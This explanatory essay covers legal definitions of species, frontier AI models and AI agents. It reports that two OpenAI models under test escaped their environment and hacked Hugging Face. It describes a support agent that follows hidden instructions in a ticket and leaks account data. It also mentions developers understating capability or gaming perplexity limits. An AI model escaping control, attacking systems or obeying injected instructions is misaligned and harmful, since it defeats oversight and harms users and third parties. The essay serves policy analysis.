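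Some commenters on the draft wanted the agencies to protect only populations that never breed with others. The agencies refused, partly because some recognised species would fail that test. They allowed genetic evidence but did not require it. They also admitted that using national borders to separate populations was sometimes a matter of policy and not science, after a National Research Council committee had found no sound scientific reason for it. A national law mainly affects what happens within one country, so the border is a reasonable choice for this purpose even though it has no biological meaning.

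Words such as "markedly" and "significant" leave a lot to judgement. The agencies declined to list everything that could make a population significant, but promised to explain each decision. Congress had told them to list populations "sparingly", and by 1996 only about 30 of the more than 300 native vertebrates listed were populations. According to High Country News, about 75 per cent of all listings are full species, 20 per cent are subspecies and 5 per cent are population segments.

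Under the definition, officials can protect a single population of fish but not of butterflies or orchids, because the 1978 amendment limited the protection of single populations to vertebrates. This limit is hard to defend, and the agencies acknowledged that it is inconsistent, but only Congress can remove it.

### Hybrids and the red wolf

The Act does not settle how to treat hybrids. Mallet and colleagues think it reflected the biological species concept, which was popular when Congress passed the Act and made hybrids look like unnatural failures of reproductive isolation. Officials at first generally denied hybrids protection, but they withdrew that policy in 1990, as biologists were realising how often species exchange genes. The agencies proposed a replacement in 1996 but never adopted it.

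A simple rule for hybrids would be difficult to write. Protecting all of them could mean protecting the offspring of a rare native trout and an introduced one, even when those offspring threaten the native fish. But excluding all hybrids could defeat the law's purpose. In 1995 wildlife managers released eight female pumas from Texas into Florida, where the local subspecies, the Florida panther, was suffering from inbreeding. The release produced healthier kittens and saved the population, but a rule excluding all hybrids would have denied those kittens protection.

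The red wolf of the south-eastern United States is the best-known disputed case. It was extinct in the wild by 1980, and the wolves now in North Carolina descend from a captive population with 14 founders. Red wolves can interbreed with coyotes, and in 2016 geneticists argued from whole genomes that the red wolf was a mixture of grey wolf and coyote. Opponents of the recovery programme questioned whether the government should be protecting it.

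Congress asked for an independent assessment of whether the red wolf is a valid species, and in 2019 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that it is. The committee considered body shape, behaviour and genetics together. It added that DNA from historical specimens could change the assessment, and a second National Academies report in 2020 set out a plan for further research.

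The red wolf would be eligible for protection under most classifications. The Act would still cover it as a subspecies of grey wolf, and might cover it as a distinct population. Its legal position would be doubtful mainly if it were a recent hybrid, because the agencies have no settled rule for hybrids of that kind. The same uncertainty affects coyote-like animals on the Gulf coast that carry red wolf genes. In 2025 Colossal Biosciences announced that it had cloned red wolves using cells from this population. The clones also have coyote ancestry, so a better definition of "species" would not by itself decide whether they should count as red wolves.

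### Who keeps the list?

Virologists have an international committee that decides which virus species to recognise, but zoologists and botanists have no equivalent. International codes govern the names of animals and plants. They determine which name is valid if two people have named the same animal, but not whether that animal is a species. Lists of species can therefore differ, and a government has to choose one.

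In 2017 the Australian researchers Stephen Garnett and Les Christidis argued in *Nature* that "anarchy" in taxonomy was hampering conservation. They wanted the International Union of Biological Sciences to oversee rules for deciding what counts as a species. Well over a hundred taxonomists signed a reply by Thomson, Pyle and colleagues, *Taxonomy based on science is necessary for global conservation* (2018). They accused the pair of confusing taxonomy with the rules for naming, and feared that outside control would stifle research.

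Garnett and Christidis (2018) answered in *Science-based taxonomy still needs better governance* that they wanted a process for testing proposed species "before they are accepted, not before they are published". A scientist could then propose that one antelope species is really three without customs officers having to adopt the change immediately.

The two sides then worked together when Thomson and Pyle joined Garnett and Christidis as co-authors of *Principles for creating a single authoritative list of the world's species* (2020). The first of its ten principles is that taxonomic decisions must be independent of politics, economics and other outside considerations. According to the paper, a list adjusted to help conservation might lack legitimacy for other purposes. Other principles, as summarized in *The World Checklist of Vascular Plants*, call for transparent decisions and support from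 the list's users. That paper describes a plant list that already follows many of the principles.

*Widespread support for a global species list with a formal governance system*, a later survey of taxonomists and other users, found a surprising amount of agreement that such a list was needed. But *Do we need and can we get a single authoritative list*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, argues that no single notion of species fits all of life, so one list would be a "useful fiction" for some groups and a waste of time for others. This is a fair warning about bacteria or asexual plants, but a weaker objection for birds, where people mainly need to know which decisions a list has followed.

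In June 2025, a group of ornithologists from the organisations behind the main rival checklists released AviList, a unified list that recognises 11,131 species. They needed a committee whose decisions the organisations would accept and a way to revise those decisions as evidence arrives, but they did not have to agree on the essence of a species.

Two months later, the IUCN recognised four species of giraffe instead of one, after its specialists reviewed genetic studies, skull measurements and the animals' distribution. Only about 7,000 northern giraffes remain, compared with nearly 70,000 southern ones, so a single total had hidden how rare some giraffes were. The US Fish and Wildlife Service still treated giraffes as one species, but in November 2024 it had already proposed listing the three northern subspecies as endangered.

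## What is a frontier model, and can computing power mark the boundary?

Lawmakers single out frontier models, the most capable of their time, because they might cause unusually serious harm. Several laws identify these models by the computing power used to train them. This measure works reasonably well as an early sign that a model needs a closer look, but less well as a legal boundary, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less computing power. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in American state laws, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

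The concept is a highly capable model that could do great harm. California's criterion is that training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the test is the developer's own count. The National Law Review advises companies to do a "threshold analysis" to find out whether the state's law applies to them. New York's hiring law also leaves companies to decide whether it covers them, but counting operations takes much less judgement than deciding how far a recruiter relied on a score.

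### From an executive order to three state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about models they trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had exceeded that threshold at the time, and the number has no strong technical basis. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because even a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

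President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its compute threshold remained in use. The Biden administration had reused it earlier that month in a rule on AI exports (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's legislature had put it in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that also required a model to have cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027 (ETO AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

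A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to the National Law Review, all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and notify the state of safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send risk assessments to the state.

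Earlier versions of SB 53 were broader and easier to update. One would have let the attorney general revise the definition of a "large developer" as technology changed, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. To address opponents' concerns, legislators removed that power, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, according to a later Assembly analysis. State officials must still review the definitions every year, but they can only recommend changes.

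New York's RAISE Act originally applied only to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's threshold, as does the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House. All three states have now enacted their laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A shared threshold is easier for companies to track, but the faults in California's threshold are now in New York's and Illinois's laws too.

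### The EU's two lines

The European Union uses compute at two levels. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must then document the model and have a copyright policy, among other duties. The Commission treats the figure as indicative, so a model above it that can do only one narrow task may fall outside the category.

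The AI Act itself sets the second line, at 10^25. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, so the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the Commission and can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, for example because of its test results or its number of users.

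The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and treats compute only as evidence that a model has them. California's law makes compute part of the definition, so a developer can't get a weak model exempted if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials can't apply the law to a dangerous model trained with less. The Commission can also amend the EU threshold of 10^25 operations without a new Act, to keep up with more efficient algorithms and hardware. This flexibility gives developers less certainty, and they may have to argue with the Commission about what their models can do.

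### Working out a model's compute

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. To make a prediction for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

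Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well under half of California's threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months later, has more parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so only those go into the formula. With 14.8 trillion tokens, its compute comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of Llama's. According to DeepSeek's own results, it still beat Llama on most benchmarks. The third model in the table is invented.

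| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Invented larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware. Suppose a company has 16,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of that speed. Together the chips do 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would need about 69 days to do Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 operations and about 181 days to reach 10^26. The company can therefore estimate before training starts whether its model will exceed a given threshold.

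### Why a fixed line goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations in December 2026 would need only 10^25 about 15 months later, in early 2028.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* proposes a much higher figure for developers matching a capability that others have already reached, which would shorten the 15 months to less than seven. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, models widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Even at the sixfold estimate, a threshold set in 2023 would be badly out of date by now.

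Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the computing threshold is less clear, because the two parts of the concept imply opposite changes. If a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, the threshold should rise as companies train larger models. If it is a model that could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as developers need less computing power to produce that ability. American frontier laws address risks such as mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, which suggests lowering the threshold, but lawmakers also want to regulate only a handful of companies, which suggests raising it. Some people who disagree about the right number probably do so because they disagree about which aim matters more.

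### What Anthropic's disclosure means for SB 53

Anthropic's figures matter for SB 53 only if the company counts compute as the law does. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the company's figures include this stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are therefore probably not "frontier models" under the California law.

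Anthropic probably remains covered. SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic must still publish a safety framework. But a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a frontier model, so Anthropic could legally release most of its models without a report. A rival that matched those models and never trained a larger one would have no duties under the law. That gap is bigger, because the state might not know what such a company was building.

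How developers count operations could change these results. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the model falls outside SB 53. If the developer later trains the same model with another 2 × 10^25, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model, even if it is only slightly better. Nesov infers from data published by OpenAI and Anthropic that both are probably extending the training of existing models in this way. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes Anthropic's figures as compute for a single training run. If those figures leave out operations inherited from earlier versions, more Claude models may be above California's threshold than the disclosure suggests.

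Another difficulty is distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. SB 53 does not mention the operations that went into the larger model, so a developer could argue that they don't count towards the smaller one. It also doesn't mention the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which a recital of the EU's AI Act counts. And it doesn't distinguish between high- and low-precision operations, although chips can do more low-precision operations in the same time. Two developers could therefore do similar work and report quite different totals.

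Outsiders can't easily check training compute totals. Kaplan noted that public estimates of Anthropic's were typically too high. Nesov had estimated about 3 × 10^26 for one line of Claude models, but concluded after the disclosure that several of them were probably below 10^26. An inspector with access to the company's records could get a much more accurate figure, but the public depends on what developers choose to reveal.

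backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a smaller cluster might escape notice. Nesov replied that it depends how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. A model as strong as Anthropic's best might still take more than 10^26 operations even with the latest methods. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the disclosure doesn't make it irrelevant.

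### Too many models or too few?

Before the disclosure, critics worried mainly that compute thresholds would cover too many models. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26. The Center for Data Innovation cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI says its projections will probably be too low once a threshold falls well behind the frontier, because developers are less likely to document their smaller models publicly.

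Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They also considered a moving threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far. Under that rule, the middle forecast stays at about 14 to 16 new models a year. A moving threshold would keep the number of covered models small, but it could release a dangerous model from regulation because somebody had trained a much larger one.

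The forecasts and the disclosure are compatible. As compute gets cheaper, more companies can afford to pass 10^26, including some with inefficient methods and unremarkable models. The most efficient developers can reach the frontier with less. The threshold can therefore cover models that are not at the frontier while missing some that are. Lowering it to 10^25 would probably cover more of the capable Claude models, but also many models that are no longer near the frontier.

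How serious each error is depends on what the law requires. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. If that is the purpose, covering an unremarkable model creates some paperwork for its developer, while missing a frontier model deprives the state of the evidence it wanted. This favours a lower threshold for disclosure than for restrictions on training or release. The Center for Data Innovation, by contrast, worries about the cost of audits and reports for developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

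### The case for compute

Compute has three advantages as a criterion. Developers can estimate it before training, so a regulator can learn about a model in time to ask for safeguards. It is easy to calculate, since developers must plan how many chips they need anyway. And although people disagree about what to count in borderline cases, a company would find it hard to explain away a large error, because chips, electricity and cloud services leave records.

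*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends using training compute only as a first filter. Regulators would use it to find models that might be risky and require their developers to notify the authorities. They would then examine those models more closely, for example by testing them, and use the results to help decide what safeguards to require. They would also update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology changes. On this view, a harmless model above the threshold leads to little more than an unnecessary inspection. The weakness is that this process can't catch risky models below the threshold, because regulators examine only the ones above it.

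That weakness has grown as training methods have changed. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that compute was a reasonable proxy when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, then made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Developers now also rely on distillation, artificial data and reinforcement learning, which regulations often don't count properly. Some models also improve their answers by doing more computation each time somebody asks a question. This computation doesn't count as training, so two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

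A computing threshold, like the 95 per cent threshold for bacterial species, is a number chosen for convenience. Unlike bacteria, AI developers can deliberately avoid being classified, for example by planning a training run to stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under a threshold of 10^26.

### Capability scores

Capability is much closer than compute to what lawmakers care about, so a law could define frontier models by how well they perform. But single tests go out of date quickly, because models score near the maximum on most benchmarks within years or even months, as Ho and colleagues point out. They instead estimate the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models together, on one scale. This lets them compare an old model with a new one even if nobody has given both the same test.

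Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind. In the data behind its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set the line at 155, the model's estimated score would be below it, but its true ability might well be above it. Lawyers could argue over which benchmarks to include, and adding a new one could move an unchanged model across the line.

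Timing is a more serious problem. Developers can try to forecast a model's score, but nobody can measure it until the model exists. Developers can also make a model look weaker by testing it without tools or limiting its reasoning time, and a company near the line would have a reason to do so. A general score is still only a proxy for danger. A model that is excellent at mathematics might be weak in virology, while a specialised biological model with a low overall score might be much more dangerous.

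A threshold based on a fixed score would need updating too. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years it studied as in the previous two. Lawmakers who want to cover only the leading models would have to keep raising the threshold. But if they are worried about a specific danger, a test for that danger has an advantage over a compute threshold, because it doesn't need adjusting when training gets more efficient.

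### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. According to Kaplan, companies would not cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The proposal was meant to slow development, not to define frontier models in law, but a statute could use the same measure.

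Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If it gives the right token a probability of one quarter every time, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, in this case 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

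Loss has one clear advantage over compute as a boundary. If a company gets the same pretraining result with a tenth of the operations, the model's compute falls but its loss stays the same, so a boundary based on loss would still cover it. Kaplan also values loss because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. No threshold based on loss could separate them. SB 53's compute threshold does better here because it counts the operations used in reinforcement learning.

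Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, as Lorica explains, although that stage has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the time to find better ways to train models, and they could then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted. These objections would matter less if loss were used only to decide who must report to a regulator, because such a rule would not stop anyone from training.

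Pachocki himself acknowledged that loss is hard to compare between companies, doesn't correspond to specific dangers and leaves out progress after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily solve the comparison problem by giving every company the same test text.

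Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Whenever the test text contained a Z, the model would give it a probability of zero. Since −ln(p) grows without limit as p approaches zero, the model's perplexity would be infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but a company might also change how it divides text into tokens or train for something other than predicting the next token, and it could be unclear whether that was cheating. They still support Pachocki's proposal as one part of a wider set of limits.

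### Regulating companies instead of models

Lawmakers could also choose which companies to regulate by their revenue or research spending, then apply the rules to everything those companies build. Both figures are easy to check because accountants already audit them, and neither depends on how a company trains its models. SB 53 partly takes this approach with its $500 million revenue threshold, but the threshold applies only to companies with a model above 10^26 operations.

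Sponsors of ballot measures in California have proposed broader tests. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or revenue, and more than 500 AI employees. It also lists training compute above 10^26, a figure that a commission could adjust. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) summarised a measure that combines such tests of scale with a capability threshold, also set by a commission, so the law would not cover a company just because it is rich.

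Company-based rules can cover models that nobody outside the company has used. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold. The reason seems to have been the law's definition of an incident more than compute, since SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation.

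The EU's rules did cover the incident, according to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), and OpenAI notified the authorities there. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that EU law did not require an independent investigation. Including a model in the legal category is therefore not enough, because the law must also attach useful duties to that category.

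A company's size can also be misleading. A small start-up with an efficient method might train a frontier model before it has any revenue, while a large company might earn billions from ordinary AI products. Research spending is probably a better guide than revenue, but a company that uses AI to do its research may need to spend less. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates its compute. A regulator could judge risk better from these figures than from revenue, but only the companies can produce them, and outside auditors would have to check them to make them credible.

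The table compares the candidates by the three advantages of compute and by their most serious error.

| Boundary | Known before training? | Cheap to check? | Hard to dispute? | Most serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, with access to records | Mostly, if the law specifies what to count | Misses capable models with efficient training |
| Capability score | No, only a forecast | Moderately | No, results depend on the tests | Misses specialised but dangerous models |
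| Pretraining loss | No, only a forecast | Moderately, with a shared test text | No, companies can manipulate it | Misses gains from reinforcement learning |
| Revenue or research spending | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Mostly | Misses small companies with capable models |

None of these measures is sufficient alone, but their errors differ, so a law could use several. For example, it could require a company to report if it passed either a compute threshold or a spending threshold, and then use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which of its models need stricter safeguards. Someone would also need the power to change the thresholds, as the Commission has in the EU and as the attorney general would have had under the early version of SB 53. This would be more complicated than California's present rule, but a developer could no longer escape every duty by training a strong model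 with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations.

California may come to rely less on the frontier line. In November 2026 Newsom's administration recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, along with independent testing and a power to limit AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). If the standards apply to every AI company, the frontier line will matter less, but legislators will have to decide what counts as an AI company. That could repeat the EU's trouble with "AI system", this time for any business that builds its own model.

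## What counts as an AI agent?

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Nearly every current definition covers a coding system that works alone for hours, but they differ on whether to include simpler software, such as a chatbot that searches the web, and teams of agents. The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by not using the term as a legal category. Its duties depend mainly on what a system is for and who built or uses it. This approach works well for some risks but leaves gaps for others.

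### Three older meanings

In philosophy, an agent is usually a being that acts for reasons. In law, it is someone with authority to act for another person, the principal. In computer science, it can be almost anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them.

Suppose a program books flights for a traveller. A computer scientist would call it an agent because it reads prices and makes bookings. A lawyer would ask whether those bookings bind the traveller, and a philosopher might doubt that the program has reasons for what it does.

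A human agent can bind a principal to a contract, sometimes without permission, if the principal's conduct led the other party to believe that the agent had authority. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that technical definitions do not require an AI agent to have legal authority. They note that Anthropic has told investors it is unclear when an AI agent's actions could bind the user. They also propose a registry to fix this, so they have an interest in stressing the problem, but calling a program an "agent" plainly doesn't settle whether its actions bind the user.

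A company can be responsible for what its software does even if the software is not an agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading statements by its chatbot. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the tribunal called "remarkable". The decision did not depend on whether the chatbot was an agent in the technical sense.

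Policy writers use both the technical and the legal meaning. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 papers and found that some treated agentic AI as a system that pursues goals by itself, and others as the agent of a principal. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes a more modest kind of agency that avoids the philosophical question of whether a system has reasons of its own. People give the system a goal and some constraints, and it works out the means. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination but not every turn.

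### The payroll program

In the 1990s, researchers were already arguing about which programs were agents. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared ten definitions and suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind. One definition required an agent to act in the real world, which excluded all software. Another, from a well-known textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, was too broad. It covered anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes every program if input counts as perceiving and output as acting.

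Franklin and Graesser tested several of the definitions on a payroll program. IBM's definition required "some degree of independence or autonomy", and they asked whether the program would qualify if it started itself on a certain day of the month.

"Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time. The system must pursue its own agenda, and its actions must affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because paying salaries does not normally change what it reads next and because it is inactive between runs. A thermostat qualifies, because switching on the heating changes the temperature it will measure.

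Franklin and Graesser accepted this odd result. They thought their category was probably too large to be useful, and suggested narrowing it for particular purposes by requiring properties such as learning or communication. Lundgren and Wood propose the same structure for autonomous weapons, with a neutral basic definition and additions for each rule.

### What current definitions require

IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as guidance. Because there is no consensus on a definition, the framework lists features that agents usually have: they plan, make decisions and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal the user has set. The January version, which Raji and Bashir quote, did not mention decision-making; IMDA added it in May.

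In February 2026 the OECD published a comparison of existing definitions, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources the OECD reviewed mentioned objectives and outputs, and most mentioned autonomy. Many, but not all, mentioned influence on the environment and the ability to adapt. The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs.

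Researchers who study how to control agents often use a narrower definition, under which software is an agent only if it chooses its own steps while it runs. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) call a system an agent if a language model determines the actions, their order and their number at run time. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats this loop. They acknowledge that chess engines and self-driving cars have such loops too, but they study only agents built on language models.

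The most demanding of these definitions comes from Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, who list five features:

1. The system breaks a goal into smaller tasks.
2. It uses outside tools, such as databases or web browsers.
3. It carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one.
4. It changes something outside itself, for example by sending an email or making a payment.
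5. It adjusts its plan according to the results.

### Five cases

The table applies five of these definitions to a thermostat and four systems that use language models: a script, a chatbot, a coding system and a team of coding systems. The script follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. At seven every morning, it has a language model summarise the night's customer emails, then emails the summary to a manager. The chatbot can search the web several times before it answers, but can't change anything outside the conversation. The coding system receives a description of a fault, edits files, runs tests and keeps trying for hours. In the team, one coding system divides the work among several others.

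| Case | Franklin and Graesser | OECD | IMDA | Kaptein and colleagues | Nannini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Scheduled script | No | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Chatbot with web search | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, if it plans its searches | Yes, if the model decides when to search | No, it changes nothing outside the chat |
| Coding system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
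| Team of coding systems | Yes, and so is each member | "Agentic AI" | "Agentic AI" | Several agents | Yes, if it is one system |

A thermostat acts without human help but cannot plan. In the OECD's terms, it has autonomy, the capacity to act without direct human involvement, but not agency, which also involves forming goals and reasoning about them. This case matters little in practice, because a law on AI agents would normally cover only AI systems, and a simple thermostat is not one, since it follows a rule that a person wrote.

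A scheduled payroll script with a language model inside runs unattended and sends an email nobody has checked, but a programmer chose every step. It still counts as an agent under looser definitions. PPC Land reports that Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, defined agents in its developer survey as autonomous software that uses AI and can operate with little or no direct human intervention. About half of the respondents used agents or planned to, but that figure partly depends on how many of them counted their scripts.

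The distinction is also less sharp in practice than in the table. IMDA says that most agents in businesses are hybrids that combine fixed rules with some autonomy. If the programmer lets the model decide whether to forward an email to the legal department, the model chooses one action but not the number of steps. Kaptein and colleagues do not make clear whether that is enough to make the system an agent. A fixed script can do serious harm, for example by rejecting loan applications, so a system that isn't an agent may still need regulation.

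Definitions of an AI agent differ on whether a chatbot that only reads information is acting. IMDA gives searching the web as an example of an action, but *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) adopts a definition under which an agent must change the state of other systems. The reason is that mistakes by such an agent can spread into records and later decisions, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody relies on it.

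That line is sensible for many purposes, but reading can still cause harm. A search query can reveal confidential information to an outside company. Kaptein and colleagues describe a customer service agent that retrieves a support ticket containing hidden instructions, follows them and discloses account data. The breach comes from the sequence of steps, since retrieving a ticket and answering a query are both ordinary.

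The definitions in the table all count the coding system as an agent, but stricter requirements could exclude it. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agentic systems as able to formulate goals, whereas in Singapore's framework the user sets the goal. The coding system chooses sub-goals, such as finding out which file causes the fault, but not its overall task. A law that required an agent to choose its own overall goals would exclude most products that companies sell as agents, much as Britain's 2017 definition of autonomous weapons excluded every weapon Britain had.

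Blycha and colleagues also require an agent to act without a human approving each action, whereas IMDA's framework includes arrangements in which a person reviews every action. If a programmer has to confirm each edit, the coding system is an agent under IMDA's framework but not under Blycha and colleagues' definition. Turning off the confirmation setting would make it an agent under both.

The OECD generally reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents, while Singapore's IMDA also uses the term for one agent working alone. A company that follows both usages could therefore describe the same single-agent coding system as agentic AI in Singapore and as only an AI agent in an OECD survey.

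A team of agents can also be an agent. Franklin and Graesser described Sumpy, a program that looked after computer files. One part wandered through the file system, others compressed and backed up files, and another put Sumpy to sleep when the computer was busy. Each part met their definition of an agent, and so did Sumpy as a whole. Blycha and colleagues also count several agents acting together as an agent. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes competing agents in its definition of a multi-agent system, but it is less natural to call two rival companies' agents a single agent when they are negotiating a price with each other.

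### The model, the software around it, or the whole system?

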